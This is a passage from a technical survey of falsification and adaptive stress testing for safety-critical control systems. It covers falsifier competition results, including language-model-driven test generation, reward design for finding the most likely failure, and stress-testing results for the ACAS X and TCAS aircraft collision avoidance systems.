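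*Tree search* treats the signal as a series of choices. FalStar, a tool by Gidon Ernst and co-authors, extends the signal one segment at a time and tries coarse values and long segments before finer ones. Its successor, ForeSee, applies Monte Carlo tree search to the requirement instead of the signal. The branches are the terms of the formula, and the search runs more simulations on branches that have scored well. ForeSee avoids the scale problem by choosing which terms to target before CMA-ES looks for a signal that violates them.

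In *reinforcement learning*, an agent observes the system's current outputs, chooses the next input, and receives a reward. Over many runs it learns which inputs lead to high rewards. According to Corso and colleagues, Takumi Akazaki and co-authors in effect used e^(−ρ) as the reward in 2018, where ρ is the robustness score. A score of 5 gives a reward of 0.007 and a score of −1 gives 2.7, so nearly all of the reward comes from runs that fail or come close to failing. CRLFal, which entered the competition in 2026, rewards the agent at each step according to how much the system's latest behaviour contributed to a violation.

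### What the competition found

In the competition, each tool gets ten attempts to falsify each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The benchmarks include the gearbox, the five cars, an F-16's ground collision avoidance system, a pacemaker, and a steam condenser controlled by a neural network. The teams run their own tools, and the organisers check the failing signals with an independent program when that program supports the benchmark.

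The table gives Khandait and colleagues' results under the rules that fix the signal format. Each cell shows how many of the ten attempts found a violation and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those attempts. ConBO-LS is a form of Bayesian optimisation, and GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to generate the next signals.

| Requirement | Random | ConBO-LS | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
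|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 5 (1,131.7) | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1) |
| Car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 10 (20.5) | 10 (10.1) | 10 (40.7) | 10 (34.0) | 10 (36.4) |
| If engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 | 10 (472.2) | 6 (782.2) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (316.7) |
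| The same kind of limit at 4, 8 and 20 seconds together | 10 (149.0) | 10 (239.2) | 10 (42.8) | 10 (163.2) | 10 (350.8) |
| Gaps between the five cars (CC5) | 10 (37.4) | 10 (32.2) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52.2) | 7 (250.9) |

Random search does surprisingly well. On the combined limit at 4, 8 and 20 seconds, it needed fewer simulations than every tool in the table except CRLFal. When about 0.7% of the possible signals are failures, random search finds one after 149 simulations on average, so a cleverer method has to learn something useful in fewer runs to beat it. ConBO-LS has little room to do this because it draws 100 random signals before it starts optimising. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ConBO-LS, which spreads one budget of 1,500 simulations over all the requirements of a benchmark.

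Random search in the competition draws control points uniformly from their ranges, whereas the random testing that certifiers use draws from a disturbance model. If 0.7% of uniformly drawn signals violate a requirement, the system could violate it far more or far less often on the road.

Random search fails when the violating signals occupy a tiny part of the space. If a violation needs four control points to be in the top 5% of their ranges, only one random signal in 160,000 will cause it. The speed limit of 120 is probably such a case, because in Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' version even constant full throttle barely exceeds it. ATheNA, which uses simulated annealing, found no violation in ten attempts, even though its developers had given it an extra score that rewards a high throttle and a light brake.

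Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner, partly because many teams attempted only some of the requirements and some tools need tuning for each requirement. CRLFal has the strongest record in the table, but it needed twice as many simulations as random search on the first-gear requirement.

### Language models as falsifiers

A language model has information about throttles and brakes from its training text, which a purely numerical optimiser lacks before its first run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues prompt a language model with the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, the ten most recent tests with their scores, values of the output signals, and the moment that determined each score. The model returns one new list of control points.

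Using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, this tool came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements when compared with the best 2025 competition entry for each. On six requirements, including the speed limit of 120, it found a violation with its first simulation in all ten attempts. The language model could use only 100 simulations per attempt, to limit the cost, while the other tools could use 1,500.

Most of the advantage on the speed limit comes from naming the inputs and stating the requirement in the prompt. In a separate test with a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, the researchers first listed the inputs only by number and gave only the scores. The model needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one of ten attempts. When the prompt named the inputs and stated the requirement, the model succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. An engineer could have proposed the same test, full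 throttle and no brake, without any search. For harder requirements, feedback from earlier runs matters more. On the limit of 50 in the first 8 seconds, adding the output values and the decisive moment to the prompt cut the average from 50.7 simulations to 9.3. GLLMPro's prompt contains the requirement and past scores but not this feedback, which may partly explain why it needed 316.7 simulations, though the two tools also used different models and signal formats.

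Names can also mislead the language model. On CC5, gpt-5-nano found a violation in all ten attempts when it saw only numbered inputs, but in only five when it saw the names and the requirement. On a neural network that positions a magnet, random search found a violation in all ten attempts, after 38.6 simulations on average, while the main tool's language model succeeded in only one. The cap of 100 simulations doesn't explain the difference, since at that rate random search would succeed within 100 simulations about 93% of the time.

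A method that needs fewer simulations can still take longer. On the gearbox, each step with gpt-5-mini took 81.8 seconds on average. For the three combined speed limits, the language model needed 3.1 simulations and random search needed 58.8, so random search would finish sooner whenever a simulation takes less than about 4.5 seconds. The language model makes more sense when each simulation takes minutes or hours.

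### When a search finds nothing

No tool in the 2026 competition found a violation of the steam condenser requirement. FReaK, which did not enter that year, had found one in all ten attempts the year before, after 45.1 simulations on average. An engineer with only the 2026 results might have concluded that the controller was safe.

Some methods try to estimate whether failures exist even when the search finds none. *Part-X* presents an algorithm that divides the input space into regions, estimates which ones contain failures, and bounds the probability that failures exist. In the 2026 competition, it found no violation of one requirement on the five cars (CC4), and its 95% interval for the failing share of the space was zero to zero. ForeSee and CRLFal each found violations of that requirement in eight of ten attempts. The interval was also zero to zero for the requirement that the car stay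 in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, even though Part-X found violations in all ten attempts. Random search needed 74.1 simulations on average to violate that requirement, which suggests that more than 1% of the signals fail. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse these intervals in depth, and on this evidence the intervals are unreliable.

A failed search also leaves little to reuse. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, Waga (2020) instead uses the simulation runs to learn a simplified, finite-state model of the system. A program can check this model exhaustively against one requirement after another and test any violation it finds on the simulator. If it finds none, and further tests show no difference between the model and the simulator, it reports that the system meets the requirement. Waga notes that this verdict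 can be wrong because the tests can miss a difference.

*Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (Akella, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which simulation results guarantee how the real system will behave, with a known probability. Its theorem covers requirements to reach a target or to stay within safe limits. It assumes a score that changes by at most L when the trajectory shifts by one unit, and a simulator whose trajectories stay within a distance ε of the real ones with a known probability. If the worst simulated score over all environments is at least L × ε, the real system meets the requirement with at least that probability. Suppose the score is a distance in metres, L is 1, and the simulated path stays within 0.3 metres of the real one in 95% of runs. A worst score of 0.4 then guarantees success with a probability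 of at least 95%. This holds only if 0.4 is the true minimum. A search that stops early gives only the lowest score it has found, and if it missed a signal that scores 0.1, the guarantee no longer holds.

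## Adaptive stress testing and the most likely failure

A falsifier can nearly always find a failure in traffic. *Adaptive Stress Testing* gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves across the line at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely failure. An engineer may accept the risk if that failure is a swerve that drivers almost never make, but she has something to fix if it is a routine lane change combined with a small error in one radar reading.

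Ritchie Lee and co-authors introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. A reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances, and its reward is higher when the run fails and when the disturbances are likely.

### The objective and the reward

Let E be the set of failure states, such as all the states in which two aircraft are in a near mid-air collision. The goal is to choose the disturbances x₀, x₁, …, x_{T−1} that

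maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T being in E.

T is the step at which the run ends, either at a failure or at the time limit. Each factor is the density of one disturbance given the state at that step. Because the method assumes that a disturbance depends on the past only through the state, the product is the density of the whole sequence, which is p(x) in most-likely-failure analysis.

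Adaptive stress testing (AST) treats the search for this sequence as a *Markov decision process*, a model of step-by-step decisions with states, actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. AST reverses the usual roles: the learning program controls the wind, the sensor noise and the other drivers, and the system under test is part of the rule that produces the next state.

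The reward has three parts:

- If the run ends in a failure, the program receives a constant *event reward* R_E, which is zero or more.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −d, where d is the miss distance.
- At every other step, it receives log p(x | s), the natural logarithm of the density of the disturbance it chose.

The program tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of these rewards over the run. For a failing run, the return is R_E plus the sum of the logs. R_E is the same for all failing runs, so their returns differ only in the sum of the logs. That sum equals the log of the product, and the logarithm is an increasing function, so the run with the largest sum also has the largest product. For example, two steps with densities 0.2 and 0.3 have a product of 0.06 and a log sum of −2.8, while densities of 0.4 and 0.1 give a lower product, 0.04, and a lower log sum,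 −3.2.

This step requires only that the logarithm is increasing. *Adaptive Stress Testing* attributes it to the logarithm's convexity, but the logarithm is concave. The article's derivation also ends by replacing the sum of logs with the product without changing the event reward or the miss distance. This preserves the ranking of two failing runs but can change how a failing run ranks against a passing one.

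The program must also count every step equally. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but here that would penalize late disturbances too little. If each step counted 10% less than the one before, the highest-scoring way to push the craft in the wind-drift example 12 units off course would be a wind that grows from 0.7 at the first step to 1.8 at the last.

### The likeliest failure in the wind-drift example

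The log density of ten pushes is −½(x₁² + … + x₁₀²) − 9.19. The constant is the same for every ten-step run, so we can leave it out. The most likely failure is the sequence with the smallest sum of squares among those that add up to 12 or more. For a given total, equal pushes have the smallest sum of squares, so this is a push of 1.2 at every step, with a score of −½ × 10 × 1.44 = −7.2. The single push of 12 followed by still air scores −72. A push of 1.2 is unremarkable by itself, but ten in a row on the same side are rare.

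Suppose the tester uses the three-part reward with no event reward and a miss distance of 12 minus the total drift. Among passing runs with total drift D, the best has ten equal pushes of D/10, and its return is −D²/20 − (12 − D). This is highest at D = 10, where it equals −5 − 2 = −7.0, better than the −7.2 of the best failing run. A perfect optimiser would therefore return a near miss and report that it had found no failure. If the reward used the product of the densities instead of the sum of their logs, the optimiser would pick the failing run, because the density of ten pushes is never more than about 0.0001 and almost any miss distance outweighs it.

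An event reward of just over 0.2 solves the problem, but the reward needed depends on the scale of the miss distance. If the tester multiplies the miss distance by 0.1, for example by recording it in larger units, the best passing run has a total drift of 1 and a return of −0.05 − 1.1 = −1.15. The event reward must then exceed 6.05. For any multiplier w below 1.2, the event reward must exceed 5(1.2 − w)².

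| Multiplier on the miss distance | Drift of the best passing run | Its return | Event reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −7.0 | more than 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −4.75 | more than 2.45 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −1.15 | more than 6.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | more than 7.2 |

Adding a distance to a log density sets how much likelihood the program should give up to get one unit closer to failure. Nobody can calculate the right event reward for a real system in advance, because it depends on the likelihood of the most likely failure, which the search is meant to find. Testers therefore choose a value larger than necessary. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give failures a reward of zero and every other run a large penalty. The penalty is 10,000 for balancing a pole on a cart, 100,000 for a car at a crosswalk, and infinite for aircraft.

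Corso and colleagues describe two other ways to combine the terms. The first is a piecewise objective for the search to minimise, equal to the safety score for passing runs and to −p(x) for failing ones. It ranks every run in the wind-drift example correctly. The second is a single formula that may be easier to optimise, the safety score minus λ × p(x), where the tester chooses λ. This formula fails in the wind-drift example if the safety score is 12 minus the drift. The score keeps falling as the wind gets stronger, while p(x) can contribute only a bounded amount, so for any λ the minimum is at the strongest wind the simulator allows. The event reward in AST avoids this problem because it is the same for all failures, however severe.

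The likelihood term is also easy to get wrong. For their crosswalk example, Koren and colleagues replace the log density with a penalty equal to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance is from its mean. For a single push in the wind-drift example, this is the size of the push. Ten pushes of 1.2 therefore get the same total penalty as one push of 12, although the first sequence has more than 10²⁸ times the probability density. Half the squared distance would rank them correctly, because that is the term in the log of a normal density. Their general formula also subtracts a term that they recommend making proportional to log P(a), the log-likelihood of the chosen disturbance. Taken literally, this rewards unlikely disturbances, so anyone implementing it should check the sign.

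Without a miss distance, the likelihood term can lead the program away from failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that the program may learn to take only likely actions. For example, the best passing run in the last row of the table is ten steps of still air.

### When the simulator hides its state

The program described so far can read the simulator's state and pick a disturbance directly, but often neither is possible. The US Federal Aviation Administration gave testers its collision avoidance software in compiled form, and the software kept internal state between calls that it did not expose. Large simulators also tend to have many modules that each keep their own state, which is laborious to collect in one place.

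*Adaptive Stress Testing* gets around this by having the program choose the seeds for a *pseudorandom number generator*, which produces numbers that look random but depend entirely on a starting value, the *seed*. Before each step, the program sets the seed, and the simulator then draws a disturbance from the disturbance model as usual. The same seed in the same state always gives the same disturbance and next state. The article calls a simulator controlled this way a *seed-action simulator*. It needs only three operations: reset to the starting state, advance one step with a given seed, and report whether the run has ended. After each step, it returns the density of the disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance.

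Because the program cannot save a hidden state, it identifies the state by the seeds that led to it. If it used seeds 4, 17 and 9 in the first three steps, it can return to that point by resetting the simulator and replaying those seeds in order. The result of a search is also a list of seeds, which developers can replay to watch the failure. But replaying the seeds may lead to a different state if the simulator's result also depends on the clock or on which of two processes finishes first.

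A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog suggests this approach for organisations that don't want to expose any of their system's workings. Its drawback is that seeds with nearby numbers, such as 17 and 18, are no more alike than any others, so methods that learn from nearby inputs, such as Bayesian optimisation, don't work. The program also can't set a push to 1.2 directly. It can only draw seeds, observe what they produce, and reuse the good ones. Seeds drawn at random produce disturbances at their natural frequency, so in the wind-drift example it takes about nine seeds on average to get one push of 1.2 or more.

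### Growing the tree

The search algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Each node in the tree is a list of seeds, starting with the empty list at the root. Every iteration simulates one complete run:

1. *Search.* Starting at the root, the program chooses a seed at each node, either a new one or one that it has already tried there, and advances the simulator by one step.
2. *Expansion.* When it reaches a list of seeds that is not yet in the tree, it adds that list as a new node.
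3. *Rollout.* From the new node onwards, it draws random seeds until the run ends.
4. *Update.* For each seed that it chose during the search stage, it updates Q, the average return from that step to the end of the run.

Under *progressive widening*, the program draws a new seed at a node only if it has tried fewer than kN^α seeds there, where N is the number of visits to the node. Otherwise it reuses an old one. Without this limit, it would draw a new seed on every visit, since there are far more seeds than it can ever try, and would never learn how good any of them was. *Adaptive Stress Testing* sets k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

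When the limit rules out a new seed, the program takes the old one with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that seed at this node. The second term is an exploration bonus that shrinks as n grows. The article sets c to 100. At a node with 100 visits, a seed that the program has tried 25 times gets a bonus of 43, and one that it has tried four times gets 107. The program therefore picks the less familiar seed unless its average return is more than 64 points lower. If the miss distance is in feet, 64 points is the same as 64 feet of separation, so c is one more setting that depends on the units of the reward.

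The tree records only the seeds from the search stage, but the best run's high return will probably come partly from a lucky rollout. The program therefore also stores the complete seed list with the highest return so far and gives that list to the tester at the end.

The wind-drift example shows how much the choice of seeds matters. The largest of six draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.27 on average, so a program that tried six seeds at each step and kept the strongest push to the right would typically reach a drift of 12 after trying 60 seeds. Trying every combination of six seeds over ten steps would take about 60 million runs. Tree search falls in between, because it has to judge each seed by what happens in the rest of the run. Among passing runs, a first push of 1 has an average return 0.5 higher than a first push of 0, but luck in the other nine pushes changes the return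 by about 3.7 either way, so the program needs about 54 runs through a seed before the error in its average falls to 0.5.

Because the program averages returns, an oversized event reward steers it toward branches where failures are common, even if another branch contains a much more likely failure. If the event reward is 100,000, a branch in which 11% of the runs fail has an average return about 1,000 points higher than a branch in which 10% do, whereas the log densities of failing runs usually differ only by tens. The separate record of the best run reduces this problem because it compares individual runs, not averages.

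Every iteration starts from the beginning because the program cannot restore a hidden state, so the total time is the number of iterations multiplied by the time for one reset and one full run. In the two-aircraft tests, each search used 2,000 iterations of at most 50 steps, or up to 100,000 simulator steps for each starting position. That many steps would take under two minutes at a millisecond per step and nearly three hours at a tenth of a second per step.

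Testing requires far fewer calls to the system under test when that system acts only once per run. *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021) tests software that turns an aircraft's planned route into a predicted flight path. The test program builds the route waypoint by waypoint in the search tree, but runs the software under test just once, at the end of the rollout. The program gets no reward until then, and the reward combines the severity of the failure with its likelihood.

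Tree search with progressive widening converges to the best solution as the number of iterations grows without limit, but a tester can't infer from this how good the solution is after 2,000 iterations. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that AST can settle on a local optimum, so in practice "the most likely failure" means the most likely one that the search found.

### A density is not a probability

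Koren and colleagues give two reasons for looking for the most likely failure. It reveals a failure mode that engineers can fix, and it bounds the likelihood of every other failure, since none is more likely. The bound holds for densities, but it doesn't limit the failure probability. In the wind-drift example, the densest failing run has a density of 7.6 × 10⁻⁸. The probability of failure is 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, nearly a thousand times larger, because an enormous number of less dense runs also fail. The density also depends on the units. Recording the pushes in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 100 for every push, or by 10²⁰ over ten pushes, but doesn't change the failure probability.

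For runs of equal length, changing the units doesn't affect which has the highest density. But AST ends a run as soon as a failure occurs, so failing runs differ in length, and the units can then change which ranks first. Suppose the craft fails as soon as its drift reaches 12 metres, at any step up to the tenth. With pushes in metres, failing in n equal pushes has a log density of −72/n − 0.92n, which is highest at nine pushes of 1.33 metres. In centimetres, each step lowers the log density by 5.52 instead of 0.92, and the maximum moves to four pushes of 3 metres. The probability of drifting 12 metres in four steps is about one in a billion, some 75,000 times lower than in ten steps. A tester can prevent this by dividing each step's density by its highest possible value, so that a step of still air doesn't lower the total. Ten pushes of 1.2 metres then rank first, whatever the units.

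*Adaptive Stress Testing* describes its densities as an "unnormalized measure of likelihood of occurrence" and uses them to compare encounters of different lengths. It calls one near mid-air collision at 40 seconds more likely than another at 50 seconds, based on densities of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The simulator advances once a second, and the pilots' commands include an acceleration. If the model draws that acceleration afresh each second as a continuous value, switching it from feet to metres would multiply the density by 3.28 per second. The switch would therefore raise the longer encounter's density by about 145,000 times as much as the shorter one's, enough to reverse the order.

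### One path among many

Structural engineers have used the most likely failure for decades under the name *design point*. They convert uncertain quantities, such as loads and material strengths, into independent standard normal variables and find the point on the failure boundary closest to the origin. Broccardo and Royset (2026), in *Beyond the Design Point*, argue that this point describes the most likely way to reach the boundary rather than the expected state of a structure that has failed. They propose adding a second point to represent the average severity of failure. When failure depends on a weighted sum of the variables, as it does in the wind-drift example, the second point is φ(β)/Φ(−β) standard deviations from the mean, where β is the distance to the design point, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. For the craft, β is 3.79 and the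 formula gives 4.03, which is a drift of 12.7. The average failing run is only slightly past the boundary, so the most likely failure describes it quite well.

Individual failing runs look less like the most likely failure, ten pushes of 1.2. About two-thirds of them include at least one push to the left, and a typical one has a density roughly 230 times lower. Ordinary runs also differ from the most likely one. Ten steps of perfectly still air have the highest density of any run, but nobody will ever see exactly that. The difference grows with the number of disturbances, and Zhang, Xu and Zio note that in high-dimensional problems the design point and its surroundings become less relevant for estimating the probability of failure.

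Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, measured how much of the full range of failures AST finds. One of their test systems was a simulated lunar lander with noise in its position and orientation readings, which took 400 random values per run. The lander fails by touching down outside the landing pad. To collect 1,000 failures for comparison, they ran about two billion random simulations, which would take 520 days on one processor core. They then took 1,000 runs from AST and calculated *coverage*, here the share of the comparison failures that had at least one AST run nearby. A run counted as nearby if it was closer to the failure than that failure's fifth-nearest neighbour in the comparison set.

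On the lander, 91% of the runs from AST failed, but their coverage was only 3%. On an F-16 ground collision avoidance system with 1,200 random values per run, coverage was 0.2%. The F-16 failure rate averaged 41% over five repetitions with a standard deviation of 49%, about what one would expect if AST had learned to cause a failure nearly every time in two repetitions and had learned nothing in the other three. Delecki and colleagues also trained a diffusion model, a type of generative model often used for images, to produce failures in proportion to their likelihood. After the same number of simulations, it covered 88% of the failures on the lander and 98% on the F-16. AST is not designed to produce failures in proportion to their likelihood, so its low coverage is not surprising.

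How much this matters depends on what the engineer needs. Ten equal pushes are enough to show that the craft can't cope with a steady wind. On the lander, however, the disturbances that cause failure fall into two groups, corresponding to steady errors in its readings that make it drift, and a search that settles on one group doesn't find the other. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) say that searches for the most extreme or most likely failure tend to converge on one failure. Their method draws samples from many starting points. *RADIUM* (2024), which deals with robot failures, also uses sampling, and weights each candidate by its prior likelihood and how close it comes to a failure threshold.

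Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that, in practice, AST also tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, and that these tend to be failures the system could not have avoided. This weakens the argument from the swerving car. Likelihood measures how often a failure can be expected, not whether better software would have prevented it, and in some traffic the swerving car may be the most likely failure. To find failures that engineers can fix, the reward has to include some notion of fault, which Corso and Du's team introduced by adding knowledge about driving.

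### When the disturbance model is wrong

An error in the disturbance model can also change which failure ranks first. Suppose the craft in the wind-drift example also capsizes if any single push reaches 3.5. If the pushes are independent, one push of 3.5 in otherwise still air scores −6.1 and ten pushes of 1.2 score −7.2, so the capsize is the most likely failure. Now suppose that gusts persist, with a correlation of 0.8 between one push and the next. Each push on its own still follows the same standard normal distribution, and the capsize still scores −6.1, but the most likely way to drift 12 now scores −1.3. An engineer who relied on the first model would start by protecting the craft against strong gusts, although slow drift is much more likely.

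AST can handle persistent wind if the state includes the current wind, because the model gives the density of each disturbance conditional on the state. The disturbance model in the aircraft tests had a different error. Some of the near mid-air collisions happened because a pilot suddenly climbed or descended toward another aircraft just as the two were about to pass. *Adaptive Stress Testing* acknowledges that such manoeuvres are even rarer than its model predicts, because the simulator leaves out the effect of traffic alerts. Real pilots receive these alerts well before the system tells them to climb or descend, which makes them less likely to blunder.

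The objective also does not account for how likely the starting state is. The tester draws a starting position and fixes it for the whole search, and the product of densities begins only with the first disturbance. A failure can therefore have a high density because the run began in a position that aircraft rarely or never reach. The article raises this doubt about one of its own examples, in which two aircraft start out heading away from each other while turning toward each other, and it is unclear how they could have got there.

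## What stress testing found in aircraft collision avoidance

The best-documented results of adaptive stress testing (AST) come from collision avoidance software for airliners. Large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft. When it predicts a collision about 20 to 40 seconds ahead, it gives the pilot a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, they exchange messages so that one goes up and the other goes down.

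ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, gives the same advisories but chooses them differently. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains that TCAS follows hand-written rules. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation, and issues the weakest advisory that leaves enough. ACAS X looks up the expected penalty for each advisory in a table, which its designers computed in advance from a probabilistic model of aircraft and pilots. They set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier advisory.

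Ritchie Lee and the other testers put a copy of the compiled ACAS X prototype from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in each simulated aircraft. The simulated pilots always obeyed its advisories, starting five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. Until then, they flew as intended or kept following the previous advisory.

With these delays, two aircraft that are each moving vertically toward the other at 70 feet per second lose 700 feet of separation before either pilot reacts. They lose about 600 more while they level off at the quarter-g acceleration that the simulator assumes.

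The search could vary only the pilots' voluntary changes of speed, climb rate and turn rate. The probabilities of these changes came from a model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory fitted to radar records of US air traffic.

### Encounters with two and three aircraft

The first test in *Adaptive Stress Testing* used a separate tree search of 2,000 runs from each of 100 starting positions for two aircraft. In 18 searches, the run with the highest return ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). This 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions were drawn from a distribution that makes an NMAC likely, and the search then chose the pilots' moves to try to cause one.

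The testers grouped the 18 failures by hand. In several of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. In one of these, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb away from the other aircraft. By the time the pilot began to climb, the pilot's aircraft had dropped below the other one, so the climb brought them together. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot again took time to respond, and the NMAC occurred 36 seconds into the run.

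In other failures, the pilot manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the advisory during the five-second delay. ACAS X handled most such cases, and the manoeuvre usually had to be very aggressive to cause an NMAC. Fast turns also contributed, because they shorten the time to closest approach and ACAS X has to estimate the other aircraft's motion from its distance, bearing and altitude. Most failures combined several of these factors, and the testers judged many of the failures very unlikely in real flying.

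The testers also placed three aircraft on a circle, all heading for its centre, so that they would meet after about 40 seconds. With 1,000 runs per search, 25 of 100 searches found an NMAC. The higher share is weak evidence of how much riskier three aircraft are, since nobody measured how often real traffic converges like this.

One of the three-aircraft patterns exposed a flaw in the design. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each pair settles which aircraft will pass above the other. With aircraft A, B and C, there are eight possible combinations of these agreements. Six are consistent, with one aircraft going up, one going down, and the one in the middle staying level. The other two form a loop, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A, which no set of altitudes can satisfy. In the failing runs, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and ACAS X told all three pilots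 to follow the same vertical rate. The aircraft closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation.

When the testers reported this, the ACAS X developers said it was a known problem with pairwise coordination that both the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on. The search had therefore found a real design flaw without access to the code.

### Failures that only one system has

When the FAA decides whether to replace TCAS with ACAS X, the useful cases are those in which ACAS X fails and TCAS doesn't. A near mid-air collision that no system could have prevented doesn't help with that decision. Testers could search for ACAS X failures and replay each one with TCAS, but the search would choose disturbances without using TCAS's behavior. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, includes both systems in the search.

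Their method runs two copies of the simulator side by side, one with the system under test and one with the baseline. Both copies receive the same random seeds, so the pilots in both make the same moves for as long as the two systems behave alike. The tree search works as before, but its reward now has five parts:

- It gains the event reward if the system under test fails.
- It loses the miss distance if the system under test doesn't fail.
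- It loses the event reward if the baseline fails.
- It gains the baseline's miss distance if the baseline doesn't fail.
- At each step, it receives the log densities of the disturbances in both simulators.

The fourth part can steer the search away from failures. For example, in one run the system under test might have an NMAC while the baseline aircraft pass 400 feet apart. In a second run, the aircraft might pass 600 feet apart with the system under test and 1,500 feet apart with the baseline. If the two runs are equally likely, the first scores 400 plus the event reward and the second scores 900. The search will then favor the second run, in which nothing failed, unless the event reward is more than 500.

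The shared seeds also no longer guarantee identical disturbances once the two systems give different advice, because the aircraft are then in different states and the same seed can produce a different turn or change of speed. A baseline aircraft may therefore avoid a collision partly because its pilot flew differently, so an engineer has to replay and compare the two runs before crediting the baseline's logic.

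The testers searched from 2,700 starting positions in each direction, with 3,000 iterations per position, and kept the ten best runs from each.

| | ACAS X fails, TCAS doesn't | TCAS fails, ACAS X doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Runs kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Kept runs with an NMAC | 28 | 39 |
| Starting positions they came from | 10 | 22 |

Several of the ACAS X failures involved aircraft climbing or descending very fast. In one, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots could do so. It then strengthened the advisories in the same directions, which pushed the aircraft together. With TCAS instead, the same encounter produced no advisory and no NMAC. In another failure, one aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS resolved the conflict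 by alerting both pilots earlier.

ACAS X alerts late partly by design, to avoid unnecessary advisories. In one set of 293,101 simulated encounters, it issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS. The differential search shows the downside of waiting, which engineers can weigh against the reduction in alerts.

The TCAS failures often involved reversals. In one, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its first advisories just as they crossed in altitude. The pilots followed the advisories and lost vertical separation. TCAS then reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again during the pilots' three-second response delay, and the near mid-air collision happened at the third crossing. ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and did not reverse them.

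### What the counts can show

The search produced 39% more failing runs for TCAS than for ACAS X, which the testers found reassuring because random simulations also show ACAS X to be safer. But counting runs is a poor way to compare the two systems. Up to ten runs come from the same starting position and search tree, so some may be small variations on one failure.

Counting starting positions gives a better comparison and a wider gap, with the search breaking TCAS from 22 positions and the other system from 10. If both systems were equally easy to break and the two sets of positions were independent, 32 positions would split at least this unevenly about 5% of the time. This is some evidence that the search breaks TCAS more easily.

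The number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) a search finds is weak evidence about risk. Suppose one system fails from ten starting positions with a probability of one in a thousand each, and another fails from 22 with a probability of one in a million each. The search reports one NMAC per failing position, whatever its probability, so it can report more than twice as many for the second system even though the first fails about 450 times as often. The count also depends on the number of iterations and on how well the miss distance guides the search, and neither affects how often aircraft come close to colliding.

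Engineers can compare the risk of ACAS X and TCAS by running both on large sets of random encounters. *Adaptive Stress Testing* includes results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory on three such sets, the largest with 75 million encounters, in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer NMACs than TCAS. These results support replacing TCAS, and the differential search finds circumstances in which ACAS X does worse.

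### How strong the baseline was

The testers also gave tree search and plain random sampling the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters. As the time limit rose, tree search found NMACs in more of the encounters, while random sampling found none at any limit. Because longer searches succeeded in more encounters, a search that finds no NMAC is only weak evidence that none is possible. A longer search might well have found NMACs from some of the 82 starting positions that produced none in the first test, and the testers say they can't tell these apart from positions where no NMAC is possible.

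Random sampling had an unusually hard task in this comparison because it had to use the same fixed starting positions as the tree search. Random testing normally draws a new starting position for each run. In the Lincoln Laboratory results, a later ACAS X prototype had an NMAC in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters from the radar-based model. The 100 two-aircraft searches used 200,000 runs in total, and at that rate 200,000 fresh random encounters would contain about 35 NMACs. This estimate is rough, since the prototype was different and the simulation settings may have been too, but it suggests that random testing can find NMACs in ACAS X in a reasonable number of runs. Tree search is better at finding a failure from a given starting position.

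The testers didn't compare against importance sampling with the cross-entropy method, which would have been a fairer baseline. Kim and Kochenderfer had already applied it to aircraft collision risk in 2016. The testers also didn't compare the differential search with random sampling.

### Flight planning software and small drones

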